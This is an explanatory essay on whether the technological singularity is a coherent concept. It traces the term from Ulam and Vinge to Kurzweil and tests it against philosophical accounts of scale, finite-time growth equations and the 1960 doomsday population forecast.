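# Is the Technological Singularity a Coherent Concept at Every Scale of Analysis?

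## What do people mean by the technological singularity?

The technological singularity is a supposed point or period at which technical progress, especially in artificial intelligence (AI), breaks with all earlier trends. Most writers who use the term expect machines more intelligent than any human to cause the break. They agree on little else, and differ over whether the singularity is a moment or an era and whether growth would be limitless or just too fast for people to follow. In 2026 several prominent AI executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, declared that the singularity had arrived, so the meaning of the word is now a practical question.

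A declaration like that can be false because the break has not happened. It can also be incoherent, meaning that it is too confused or vague for anyone to say what would make it true. Whether the idea is coherent may depend on what it describes. People apply the word "singularity" to a single AI system, a laboratory, the world economy and the whole history of civilisation, and the idea may make sense for some of these but not others.

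### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technical progress is in a memorial article, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled that he and von Neumann, both mathematicians, had discussed the accelerating progress of technology. It seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. Ulam did not say whether either man meant the phrase in this strict sense. He mentioned no intelligent machines, and he reported the conversation right after another of von Neumann's worries, that humanity might lose its present curiosity about science and turn to entirely different things.

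The statistician I. J. Good contributed the idea of ultraintelligent machines to the concept of the singularity. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which machine intelligence grows rapidly because machines design better machines.

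Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, combined the word "singularity" with Good's idea. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short opinion piece in *Omni* magazine, from January 1983, as his first attempt at the subject in print. His fuller statement, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might arise in computers that "wake up", in large networks together with their users, in people linked very closely to computers, or through biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge thought von Neumann had still had ordinary progress in mind. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and believed that without it the world would get only "a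 glut of technical riches".

*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) moved the emphasis back to the pace of progress in general. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, describes the singularity as a future period in which technical change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He treats it as the latest stretch of an acceleration that began with life. By his reckoning, the first complex cells appeared two billion years after life began, and the World Wide Web appeared fourteen years after the personal computer. He expected the growth of technology to look almost vertical before the middle of this century. He cites von Neumann in support and interprets him as meaning exponential growth, although Ulam's sentence mentions only acceleration.

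### Three readings

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He distinguished three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

He connects the accelerating change reading with Kurzweil. On this reading, advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in the future. The strong claim adds that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when new inventions will arrive. Kurzweil predicted, for instance, that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to show intelligence indistinguishable from a person's.

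Another meaning is the event horizon, or horizon of prediction, for which Yudkowsky names only Vinge as an advocate. On this view, human brains have produced all progress so far, and minds better than ours would make a future different in kind. The strong form of the claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what a superhuman mind will do requires being at least as intelligent. Similarly, predicting the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, would require playing chess at its level. But the comparison supports a weaker claim, since a player who can't predict any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that he will lose. Vinge's own view was more moderate than the strong claim. He wrote that science-fiction authors felt "an opaque wall across the future", but he also guessed at what lay behind it, and he thought the best guesses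 would start from minds that differ from ours in more than speed.

Good proposed the intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky counts himself among its advocates. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and that machine intelligence rises far above the human level before it meets physical limits. Because the claim assumes such limits, it rules out infinite intelligence, and Yudkowsky adds that growth need not follow a smooth exponential.

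In his view, the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. A person cannot consistently accept all three strong claims. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099. The strong horizon claim implies that nobody can make such a forecast, while the strong explosion claim implies that the forecast is far too low, because progress will by then run at the speed of transistors rather than neurons.

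Yudkowsky complained about muddled discussion of the singularity, but Vinge's 1993 essay had already combined all three readings under one name. It opens with the acceleration of technical progress, attributes the coming break to machines that create still more intelligent machines, and concludes that "our models must be discarded", all within a few paragraphs.

### Two images from black holes

Writers on technology have borrowed two features of black holes. The first is the singularity, the centre of the black hole, where density is infinite according to Einstein's general theory of relativity. The second is the event horizon, a boundary around the singularity from behind which no signal, not even light, can reach an outside observer. The horizon has a finite size, and the density there is not infinite.

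Vinge mostly had a black hole's event horizon in mind, the boundary that outsiders cannot see past, although the word "singularity" refers to the centre. He told *Wired* (2012) that the term had occurred to him during a panel discussion. The future after superhuman intelligence struck him as a social or technological version of a black hole, from which only a few types of information can escape. When Kelly (2010), in *Singular Visionary*, asked him about the mathematical sense, a function that goes to infinity, Vinge again gave unknowability as his reason for the name. His *Omni* piece had mentioned the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole, but there too his point was that nobody can see into it.

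Kurzweil introduces the word through the function y = 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero, and through the infinite density of a collapsed star. But he says the growth of technology will remain finite and will only appear infinite to people with present human abilities. He also describes an event horizon past which we cannot fully make sense of things, though he has found it difficult, "although not impossible", to look beyond it.

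Different evidence bears on the two images. The infinite centre is a claim about the shape of a curve, so growth figures can count for or against it. The horizon is a limit on what a particular observer can foresee. It could exist even if every growth rate stayed modest, as long as the few changes that occurred were hard enough to understand, and it could be absent from runaway growth whose outcome was easy to guess. According to an essay from the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, the horizon image also affects how people act. They come to treat the decades beyond the supposed horizon as unknowable rather than merely unknown, and they start to see haste as a virtue.

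### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Whether a quantity becomes infinite depends on how it grows. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time and never reaches infinity. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so fast that the formula reaches infinity on a finite date, called a finite-time singularity. The simplest case is Kurzweil's y = 1/x, where x is the time remaining until that date.

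In the table below, both quantities start at 1 and first double after ten years. The exponential quantity continues to double every ten years, while each doubling of the hyperbolic quantity takes half as long as the previous one.

| Size of the quantity | Year in which exponential growth gets there | Year in which hyperbolic growth gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 |
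| 8 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 16 | 40 | 18.75 |
| about 1,000 (ten doublings) | 100 | 19.98 |
| about 1,000,000 (twenty doublings) | 200 | 19.99998 |
| infinite | never | 20 |

For the first ten years or so, an observer would have trouble telling the two apart. By its twentieth doubling, the hyperbolic quantity is about ten minutes from its singularity, and it doubles infinitely many more times in those ten minutes.

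Shrinking doubling times do not by themselves produce a date at which growth becomes infinite. Kurzweil holds that in computing the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, and even this formula yields a finite number for every date. His rule for progress in general is that its rate doubles every decade. Under that rule, successive blocks of twenty years' worth of progress after the year 2000 take roughly 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The blocks keep shrinking, but slowly enough that their sum has no limit, so progress never becomes infinite. Kurzweil's informal description makes this less clear, because it says that the first block would take fourteen years and the second seven. A reader who continues the pattern by halving gets 14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on, which adds up to 28, and would wrongly conclude that progress becomes infinite in 2028.

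### Four senses of "scale"

The word "scale" has four senses that matter when asking whether the singularity makes sense at every scale. Kurzweil's book contains an example of each.

*Level of organisation* is the size of the unit described, whether a system, a laboratory, a research field, an economy or a civilisation. Kurzweil estimates that the power of information technologies doubles about every year, but that the overall rate of technical innovation doubles only every decade. An industry can therefore grow quite differently from the civilisation around it over the same years.

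*Time resolution* is the shortest interval that a description distinguishes. One of Kurzweil's charts plots the history of life and technology on a linear axis of about four billion years. Agriculture, the printing press and the personal computer fall at almost the same point at its edge, and all of recorded history looks like a single jump. A chart of the last few thousand years would show these events separately.

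A *measurement scale* is a rule for assigning numbers to a property, and it determines which comparisons between those numbers are meaningful. Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and each a thousand times faster. The claim about speed is clear because one length of time can be divided by another. For "a thousand times more intelligent" to be clear, intelligence must be measured on a scale where ratios are meaningful, and ranking minds from less to more intelligent does not provide one.

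*Standpoint* is the observer's position, for instance inside or outside the process, and the observer's speed. For Kurzweil's accelerated scientists, one calendar year would be like a millennium, so a change that looks abrupt to unenhanced people could look slow to the scientists.

### What coherence demands

A coherent concept has to be consistent, definite and unified. It is consistent if it contains no contradiction, definite if one can say what would count as a case of it, and unified if the things it covers have enough in common, beyond a name, to make one concept.

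A concept can meet one of these demands and miss another. Kurzweil's definition contains no contradiction, but farming and the steam engine also changed human life irreversibly, so it is hard to say what the definition excludes without some threshold for speed and depth. Vinge was more definite, because he said what people should see if no singularity was coming. Improvements in computer hardware would begin to level off early in the 2000s, since nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of design. Unity can fail even when each definition is clear. Yudkowsky mentions an old list of questions and answers from the Extropians, a futurist movement, that defined the singularity as the time when technology develops at its fastest, just before it slows down. That definition is consistent and reasonably definite, but it has little in common with Vinge's opaque wall.

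A claim can meet all of these conditions without being true. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. The prediction contains no contradiction, it has a deadline, and Good defines the machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. The century ended without such a machine, and we can recognize that without objecting to the idea of one.

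## What makes a concept hold at one scale and fail at another?

A litre of air has a temperature, but no single molecule in it does. Temperature is still a coherent concept, but it is scale-relative, meaning that it applies truly and usefully at some scales of description and not at others. If the singularity is a concept of this kind, it might make sense for an economy and not for a single AI system, and still be coherent. But anyone can defend a muddled idea by claiming that it holds at the right scale, so we need to explain how scale-relative concepts differ from muddled ones.

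### Why a molecule has no temperature

Once collisions have shared out the energy in a gas, the average kinetic energy of a molecule's motion through space is (3/2)kT, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant. Someone could use this formula to calculate a "temperature" from a single molecule's energy, but the result would change with every collision, several billion times a second in ordinary air. It also couldn't be used to predict which way energy will flow, as temperature can. Heat flows from hotter bodies to colder ones, but a slow molecule can easily pass energy to a fast one in a single collision.

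Temperature becomes a more useful concept as the sample grows. For a sample of N molecules, the average energy typically differs from its expected value by a fraction of about √(2/(3N)). That is 82 per cent for one molecule, 8 per cent for a hundred and under 1 per cent for ten thousand. A cubic micrometre of air holds some 25 million molecules, which brings the fraction below 0.02 per cent. No exact number of molecules marks the point where temperature starts to apply, but this does no harm, because the concept is plainly useless for one molecule and works very well for millions.

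Temperature can also fail at large scales and over short times. A house with a lit stove and frost on the windows has no single temperature, and a gas has none in the first instant after an explosion, before collisions have mixed it. Physicists do assign a temperature to a single trapped atom, but they mean either the spread of its energies over many measurements or the temperature of the surroundings with which it exchanges energy. Both definitions still depend on large numbers, whether of measurements or of particles.

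### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a general account of what such concepts refer to. He wanted to know whether beliefs exist, and his first example was a program that printed six frames of 900 dots. Each row alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, forming five black bars across the frame. Random noise distorted some frames much more than others.

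Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is a single yes-or-no choice. Dennett calls this the bit map. Another way is to describe the bars and then list the dots that don't fit them. If noise has flipped one dot in a hundred, the shortest possible list averages about 73 bits. If it has flipped a quarter of the dots, the list takes about 730. At one half, the list takes all 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing, even though the same program printed the frame. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

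Short descriptions usually leave something out, and Dennett judges them by whether someone could win money betting with them. Suppose Jones bets on the next dot using a simple pattern of bars and allows for many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to work much harder for each bet. Both get rich, and Brown's finer pattern doesn't make Jones's an illusion. Dennett also holds that two such patterns can imply different things about particular cases, with no deeper fact to settle which is correct.

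His best illustration of scale is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It uses a grid of square cells, each of them on or off. At every tick of the clock, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three on turns or stays on, and every other cell turns or stays off. This rule determines everything that happens on the grid. No cell ever moves, so the concept of motion doesn't apply to single cells. It does apply to a "glider", a pattern of five cells whose shape recurs every four ticks, one square further along the diagonal. Anyone who knows this can predict that a glider heading southeast will be 1,000 squares further along the diagonal after 4,000 ticks, provided that nothing gets in its way.

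Predicting how gliders will move takes less computation than updating every cell, but unlike a cell-by-cell prediction, it fails whenever stray debris hits a glider. The reduction in computation can be enormous. Gliders can serve as parts of a computer, in a design that by one estimate would cover about ten trillion cells. An observer who realised that such a computer was playing chess could predict its next move by thinking about chess.

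### Scale relativity and effective descriptions

The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross extended this account to everything that exists in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). In the Mindscape podcast interview *James Ladyman on Reality, Metaphysics, and Complexity*, Ladyman summed up the idea they had taken from Dennett as "to be is to be a real pattern". They call one consequence the scale relativity of ontology, meaning that what exists depends on the scale at which one asks. An example that Dennett borrows from William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, fits this claim well. An insect-eating bird tracks insects one at a time, while an anteater averages over a patch of ground full of ants and so deals with a quantity of ants rather than with individuals.

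This does not leave existence up to the observer. Under a definition Ross set out in 2000, a pattern must support predictions from at least one physically possible standpoint and encode some structure of events more efficiently than the bit map. Some aspect of those events must also be impossible to track without the pattern, which rules out a pattern that merely repeats what another already captures.

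A theory built on such patterns is an effective description, which works within a stated range of scales and makes either no predictions or wrong ones outside it. Newton's mechanics works for bodies much larger than atoms and much slower than light, and engineers still use it although Einstein's is more accurate. McKenzie writes in *On The Prospects of an Effective Metaphysics* that a central theme of Ladyman and Ross's book is that we should accept the objects of such theories as real.

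That acceptance has limits. Ladyman and Lorenzetti discuss caloric, the fluid that scientists once identified with heat. The fluid does not exist, but they argue that the theory correctly captured some structural features of the world and that later theories partly recovered them. A theory can therefore be right about the relations between quantities at its own scale while being badly wrong about what underlies them. Similarly, a growth curve's fit to the history of technology would not by itself confirm any explanation of what drives the growth.

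### Levels of description

In *Levels*, the philosopher Christian List (2016) defines a level precisely. Each level sorts all the ways the world could be into groups, and a description at that level does not distinguish between members of the same group. One level is higher than another if it sorts the possibilities more coarsely, merging groups that the other keeps apart. For example, if we describe only the state of the water in a flask as a whole, countless arrangements of its molecules fall into the same group.

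Under this definition, a statement can be true at one level and false at another without contradiction. *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality* (List, 2022) uses the example of determinism, which a toy system can illustrate. Suppose a system has four states, and state 1 always leads to state 3, while state 2 always leads to state 4. Its behaviour is deterministic. A coarser description might merge states 1 and 2 into a single state, A. From A, the system sometimes goes to 3 and sometimes to 4, and nothing expressible at the coarser level determines which. Asking whether the system is deterministic therefore makes sense only at a specified level.

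List also argues that higher-level facts can depend entirely on lower-level ones and still have no translation into lower-level language. If there are infinitely many possible lower-level worlds, there are uncountably many sets of those worlds, more than even an endless list could hold. A language has only countably many sentences, so almost all of these sets have no description in lower-level terms, and nothing guarantees that the set of worlds in which prices are rising has one.

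The argument does not prove that any higher-level sentence lacks a lower-level translation, because the higher-level language also has only countably many sentences, and the sets they pick out could all be among the exceptions. List concludes only that we cannot take a translation for granted. He credits Dewar, Fletcher and Hudetz, in *Extending List's Levels*, with finding conditions under which dependence does ensure translation. The more demanding condition requires a single description that covers both levels, and List objects that this comes close to assuming the missing link between them.

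### The tyranny of scales

An observer of the Game of Life could in principle ignore the gliders and compute every cell, but engineers can seldom compute a material atom by atom. In *The Tyranny of Scales*, Batterman (2011) asks how anyone can model a material whose dominant behaviour differs radically from one length scale to another. To predict how a steel beam bends, an engineer treats the steel as continuous and describes its response with two measured numbers, its elastic coefficients. Physicists also have good models of atoms, but deriving the coefficients from them is notoriously hard because the beam's behaviour also depends on structures of intermediate size, such as defects in the crystals. Averaging over the atoms as if they were evenly arranged leaves out these structures and gives wrong answers.

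Batterman and Green (2020) judge in *Steel and bone* that bottom-up approaches to systems like this are "almost always doomed to fail". They add that models of the intermediate scale are more than placeholders for a complete model that scientists have not yet built.

Franklin (2021), in *How the Reductionist Should Respond to the Multiscale Argument*, accepts that scientists often cannot build a large-scale model from the atoms up, but rejects the conclusion some philosophers draw from this, that smaller-scale facts cannot explain what happens at larger scales. Once scientists have found a model that works, the small-scale facts can explain why it works, and in particular why they can safely leave out so much detail. These explanations come one case at a time, so nobody can establish reductionism in general all at once.

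Both sides of this dispute agree that scientists have to work out case by case how two scales are connected. They cannot assume that the whole is a larger version of its parts, and neither can anyone who infers an economy's progress from that of one AI system.

### How finite kettles boil

Boiling is a phase transition, an abrupt change in the properties of a substance. Statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of matter from that of its particles, represents such a change as a singularity in a quantity called the free energy, F. A singularity here is a point where the function stops being smooth, such as a kink. At first sight, this standard definition seems to exclude boiling in any real kettle.

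The free energy F is −kT ln Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−E/kT) over every state the system can be in, and E is the energy of each state. In the simplest models, finitely many particles have finitely many states. Each term is positive and varies smoothly with temperature, so their sum is also positive and smooth, and so is its logarithm. F therefore has no kink. A kink can appear only in the thermodynamic limit, in which the number of particles and the volume both go to infinity while the density stays fixed. A full kettle holds a finite number of molecules, a few times 10²⁵.

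A smooth change can still be extremely abrupt. In a simplified model, N water molecules are either all liquid or all steam. Given the measured heat needed to boil water, the chance of finding steam rises from 10 to 90 per cent as the temperature increases by about 125/N degrees. For a hundred molecules, that is a little over one degree. For a gram of water, it is about four billionths of a trillionth of a degree, which no thermometer could distinguish from a true break.

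In *Taking Thermodynamics Too Seriously* (2001), the philosopher Craig Callender points out that four plausible statements cannot all be true: real systems have finitely many particles, they undergo phase transitions, statistical mechanics describes those transitions, and a phase transition requires a singularity. Callender rejects the last. Thermodynamics draws a perfectly sharp line between liquid and vapour, and he thinks it is a mistake to demand that statistical mechanics reproduce that line exactly.

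Batterman gives the infinite limit a much larger role. In *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops* (2005), he argued that phase transitions are genuine qualitative changes and that we cannot understand them without the limit, even though real systems are finite. *Idealization and modeling* makes a similar case for a drop of liquid as it breaks off. In the equations for a continuous fluid, the neck of the drop shrinks to zero width at a definite moment, whereas in a molecular simulation it is never thinner than a few molecules. Batterman still calls the continuous fluid "explanatorily ineliminable", because a fully detailed account of one drop would not show why very different drops break in the same way.

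Jeremy Butterfield, a philosopher of physics, tried to reconcile the two positions in *Less is Different* (2011) by arguing that novelty and reduction are compatible. The kink is new because no finite system has it, but mathematicians can deduce it from the theory of finite systems by taking the limit. Butterfield adds that something very close to the new behaviour already appears in large finite systems, which justifies using the infinite limit as an approximation.

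The calculation for a gram of water supports Callender and Butterfield on what happens in the kettle, since nothing there is infinite and the finite model already changes more sharply than anyone could measure. It does not settle Batterman's claim about explanation. All three accept that water boils, and none thinks a single molecule could. A singularity in a formula can represent a real and sudden change in which nothing becomes infinite. The same may be true of growth equations that give an infinite value on a certain date.

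### Is only the lowest level real?

A strict reductionist says that there are only cells in the Game of Life and only particles in a gas, and that gliders and temperatures are just ways of talking about them. List cites the philosopher John Heil, who thinks people believe in levels of reality because they infer features of the world from our descriptions of it. List replies that it would be a kind of miracle if science worked so well level by level and nothing in the world corresponded to the levels.

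This reply shows that something makes the higher-level descriptions succeed, and a reductionist can grant that, because the rule for the cells guarantees that gliders will behave as they do. But there may be no lowest level, in which case the reductionist's claim that only the lowest level is real implies that nothing is real. List notes that physicists who thought they had found the most basic constituents of matter have gone on to find smaller ones, and that the levels could continue downward forever without contradiction.

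We can ask whether a concept is coherent without resolving this dispute. Even a reductionist who regards temperature as a mere way of talking applies the term correctly to gases and does not apply it to single molecules. Franklin, who defends a form of reductionism, accepts that non-fundamental things exist.

### Does nature come in neat levels?

Potochnik, in *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels*, objects to the idea of levels itself. People order things by size, by speed and by what is part of what, and they tend to assume that these orderings agree, but often they do not. An elephant and a particle of its waste are both parts of the same ecosystem, although they differ hugely in size. A small process can also be slower than a large one. In an old water system, the solder in a single joint deforms over many years, but the network failure it eventually causes is sudden. In another of her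 examples, which Franklin retells, the spread of oak populations depends heavily on squirrels, which are about a hundredth of the height of the trees.

Potochnik (2021), in *Antireductionism Has Outgrown Levels*, argues that talk of levels has misled philosophers about how different explanations relate to one another, though she is not arguing for reduction. Craver, in *Levels*, agrees that the metaphor invites equivocation, but he defends one use of it, for mechanisms and their working parts. List's framework avoids some of the difficulty because it does not need to rank every level against every other. Biology and geology can both be higher than physics without either being higher than the other.

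Potochnik's examples are strong evidence against treating "every scale" as a single series from small to large when asking whether the singularity makes sense. A financial market involves millions of people and can collapse in minutes, while a single laboratory may need years to change direction. A claim about the singularity must therefore specify the size of the unit and the time resolution separately, and evidence that it holds for large units does not show that it holds over long periods.

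### Is usefulness too cheap a test?

A concept can be exactly defined and still be useless. Dennett's example is the "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose all the socks he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but only the centre of gravity helps predict how a body will move. A popular concept can also fail to predict anything. Astrology gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns, but Dennett remarks that people have become rich only by selling the patterns and never by betting on them.

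Compression can also be easy to achieve. A curve with enough adjustable terms will pass through any series of past figures but may still fail to predict the next one. A description just one bit shorter than the bit map would technically qualify as capturing a real pattern. With enough freedom of interpretation, a person could also "find" a game of chess in the cracks of a wall by assigning each crack to a suitable move.

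*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter criterion that closes this second loophole. It measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. For a good pattern, a short computer program can do this. The key to the cracks in the wall would be too long, because it would have to contain the whole game. Forecasts should be judged the same way. If a forecaster has to keep adjusting what counts as a "breakthrough" to keep a curve on track, those adjustments add to the length of the description.

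### Four tests

These accounts differ over what is ultimately real, but together they supply four tests for any reading of the singularity at any scale.

For a concept to hold at a given scale, its variables must be defined there. Each must mean the same thing and support the same comparisons as it does where the concept works. Being able to calculate a number is not enough, because the formula for temperature gives one even for a single molecule. A claim that machines will be a thousand times more intelligent than people has to meet this requirement before anyone can ask whether it is true.

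A concept passes the prediction test if it predicts better than a description without it. The lost sock centre has well-defined variables but fails this test. The comparison must be with the best available rival, which for a claimed break in a trend would often be the continuation of the old trend. Unlike the variables test, the prediction test usually requires evidence about what happened. A concept that fails it may still be coherent but not be useful at that scale.

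A concept that holds at one scale should survive small changes of grain. The temperature of air is almost the same whether one measures one cubic micrometre or two, but adding a seventh molecule to a group of six can change their average energy a lot. Grouping can also hide a pattern. Dennett points out that black bars ten dots wide are almost impossible to notice in a noisy frame written out in chunks of four dots, because the chunks don't line up with the bars. A sudden jump that appears when figures are grouped by decade but vanishes when they are grouped into nine-year periods is probably a product of the grouping. Every scale-relative concept fails under some large changes of grain, so such a failure doesn't show that the concept fails at its own scale.

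*Is there a stated link to the neighboring scales?* For temperature, the formula (3/2)kT provides one. The link does not have to be a complete translation, which List gives reasons not to expect. It can be, as Franklin describes, an explanation of why the smaller details make no difference. A concept can fail this test and still hold at its own scale. Engineers made sound measurements of the stiffness of steel long before anyone could relate it to atoms, but they could not have used facts about atoms to predict the stiffness of a new alloy. Similarly, without a link between AI systems and the economy, we could not infer from rapid improvement in AI systems whether an economy was approaching a singularity.

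## Can a quantity really become infinite on a date?

Taken literally, the technological singularity is the moment at which some measure of progress becomes infinite. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) uses the word this way, to mean an infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time. This reading is more definite than the others because it names a quantity and a date, and anyone can check how the date was derived.

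### How growth reaches infinity

Suppose that a quantity x grows at the rate dx/dt = a·x^(1+e), where a and e are positive constants. As a proportion of x, this growth is a·x^e, which rises as x rises. If e were zero, the proportion would stay at a and growth would be exponential. To find when x becomes infinite, collect the terms in x on one side and integrate from the starting value x0:

(x0^(−e) − x^(−e)) / e = a·t

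As x grows without limit, x^(−e) shrinks to zero and t approaches 1/(a·e·x0^e). That is the blow-up date.

Let x start at 1, with a = 0.02 and e = 1. Growth begins at 2 per cent a year, and the solution is x = 50/(50 − t). The value doubles by year 25, again by year 37.5 and again by year 43.75, and it grows without limit as year 50 approaches. The formula has no value at year 50, and for year 60 it gives −5, which is meaningless.

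The date depends heavily on e. It moves to year 500 with e = 0.1 and to year 5,000 with e = 0.01. In the second case, the growth rate would not double until x had doubled a hundred times, to about 10³⁰ times its starting value, so no realistic record of past growth could distinguish the curve from an exponential.

Multiplying the growth rate by (1 − x/1,000) adds a ceiling of 1,000, so growth slows as x approaches that limit.

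| Value of x | Year reached without a ceiling | Year reached with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.00 | 25.03 |
| 4 | 37.50 | 37.57 |
| 8 | 43.75 | 43.85 |
| 100 | 49.50 | 49.74 |
| 500 | 49.90 | 50.25 |
| infinite | 50.00 | never |

The curve with the ceiling never becomes infinite, and at year 50 it is at about 184. But the two curves reach each of the first three doublings less than six weeks apart, so a forecaster with 44 years of slightly inaccurate records could not tell whether there was a ceiling, let alone whether it was a thousand or a million. A low ceiling would show up sooner. If it were 10, the first doubling would take 29 years instead of 25.

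### The forecast for 13 November 2026

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. People who study animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. The three argued that humans are different because they communicate, and so can form coalitions against the hazards of nature. A larger population might then grow faster per head. The equation above describes this growth, with x as the number of people.

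The three fitted their equation to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. They reported a typical error of about 7 per cent. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

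Their margin of error on the date was five and a half years either way, so the exact day had no statistical meaning. It was von Foerster's birthday, which was part of the reason for choosing it, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026). Time reported in 1960 that the forecast assumed no nuclear war, a cooperative world society, unlimited food and no change in the pattern of growth. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) also says that nobody meant the population could actually become infinite.

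The population could not have come close to becoming infinite. From the spring of 2025, the formula requires it to double in less than nine months, which is shorter than a pregnancy. About eleven hours before the population would become infinite, the formula gives one person for every square metre of land.

The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, searched von Foerster's papers to find out how seriously he meant his prediction. Von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, never made this entirely clear. In an early version, humanity would "choke" to death, which the published paper changed to "squeezed". But the paper also made a practical proposal to cut the birth rate roughly in half.

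### When and why the curve left the data

The table below compares the formula's mid-year values with United Nations estimates. The estimates up to 2025 are from TRT Haber's *Türkiye, dünyanın en kalabalık 18. ülkesi oldu* (2026), a Turkish news report, and the figure for 2026 is from dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*.

| Date | Formula (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
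| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 2011 | 12 | 7 |
| 2022 | 42 | 8 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 |

For three decades the population was larger than the formula predicted. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* puts the peak growth rate at about 2.3 per cent, in 1963, when the growth rate needed to match the formula was only 1.6 per cent. By the mid-1980s the needed rate had risen above 2.3 per cent, and the actual rate had been falling for twenty years. The population was still ahead in 1987, when the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, but it lost its lead around 1993.

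This explains why papers disagree about when the forecast failed. *Models of the World human population growth* (2009) puts the start of the departure at 1960, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts it in the late 1970s. *Hominid evolution* (2010) found no clear departure even by 2010, although the original formula then gave a figure more than 50% above the true one. It had moved the infinite date further into the future, on the grounds that this gave a better long-run fit.

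The records fit dates from 2026 to 2100, so they do not establish a date. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO$_2$ Emissions* (2025) plots one divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line sloping down to zero. The points from 1700 to 2000 lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* puts the date at 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and economic output. According to the blog post *End of the world in 2026?*, a date around 2100 also fits reasonably well if one raises the exponent to 1.17.

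Population growth slowed because people had fewer children, as contraception became easier to get, women gained education and paid work, and families moved to cities. According to dpa-AFX, the average number of children per woman fell from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 now, and the UN expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The birth rate is now less than half its 1960 level, which is roughly the cut the paper called for.

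The blog post *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* adds a ceiling to the equation and again gets a reasonable fit, but a fitted ceiling does not explain the slowdown. Earth had the same physical room in 1963 as in 1993, while the relationship between the number of people and the number of births changed. A formula for total population contains no information about that relationship beyond its past average, so no one could have used it to predict the change.

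### Longer histories

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a clearer mechanism for the same pattern in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Any number of people can use the same idea, so if each person has the same chance of inventing something, technology improves faster in a larger population. For most of history, people lived close to subsistence, and better technology increased the population rather than people's incomes. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size, which is the equation above with e = 1.

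Kremer found roughly this relationship in estimates reaching back to one million BC. He also made a comparison that doesn't depend on fitting a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from one another. By 1500, the regions that had started with more land and people had denser populations and more advanced technology. This supports the claim that more people produce more ideas, but not the claim that population would become infinite on some date. In Kremer's full model, population growth falls once incomes are high enough.

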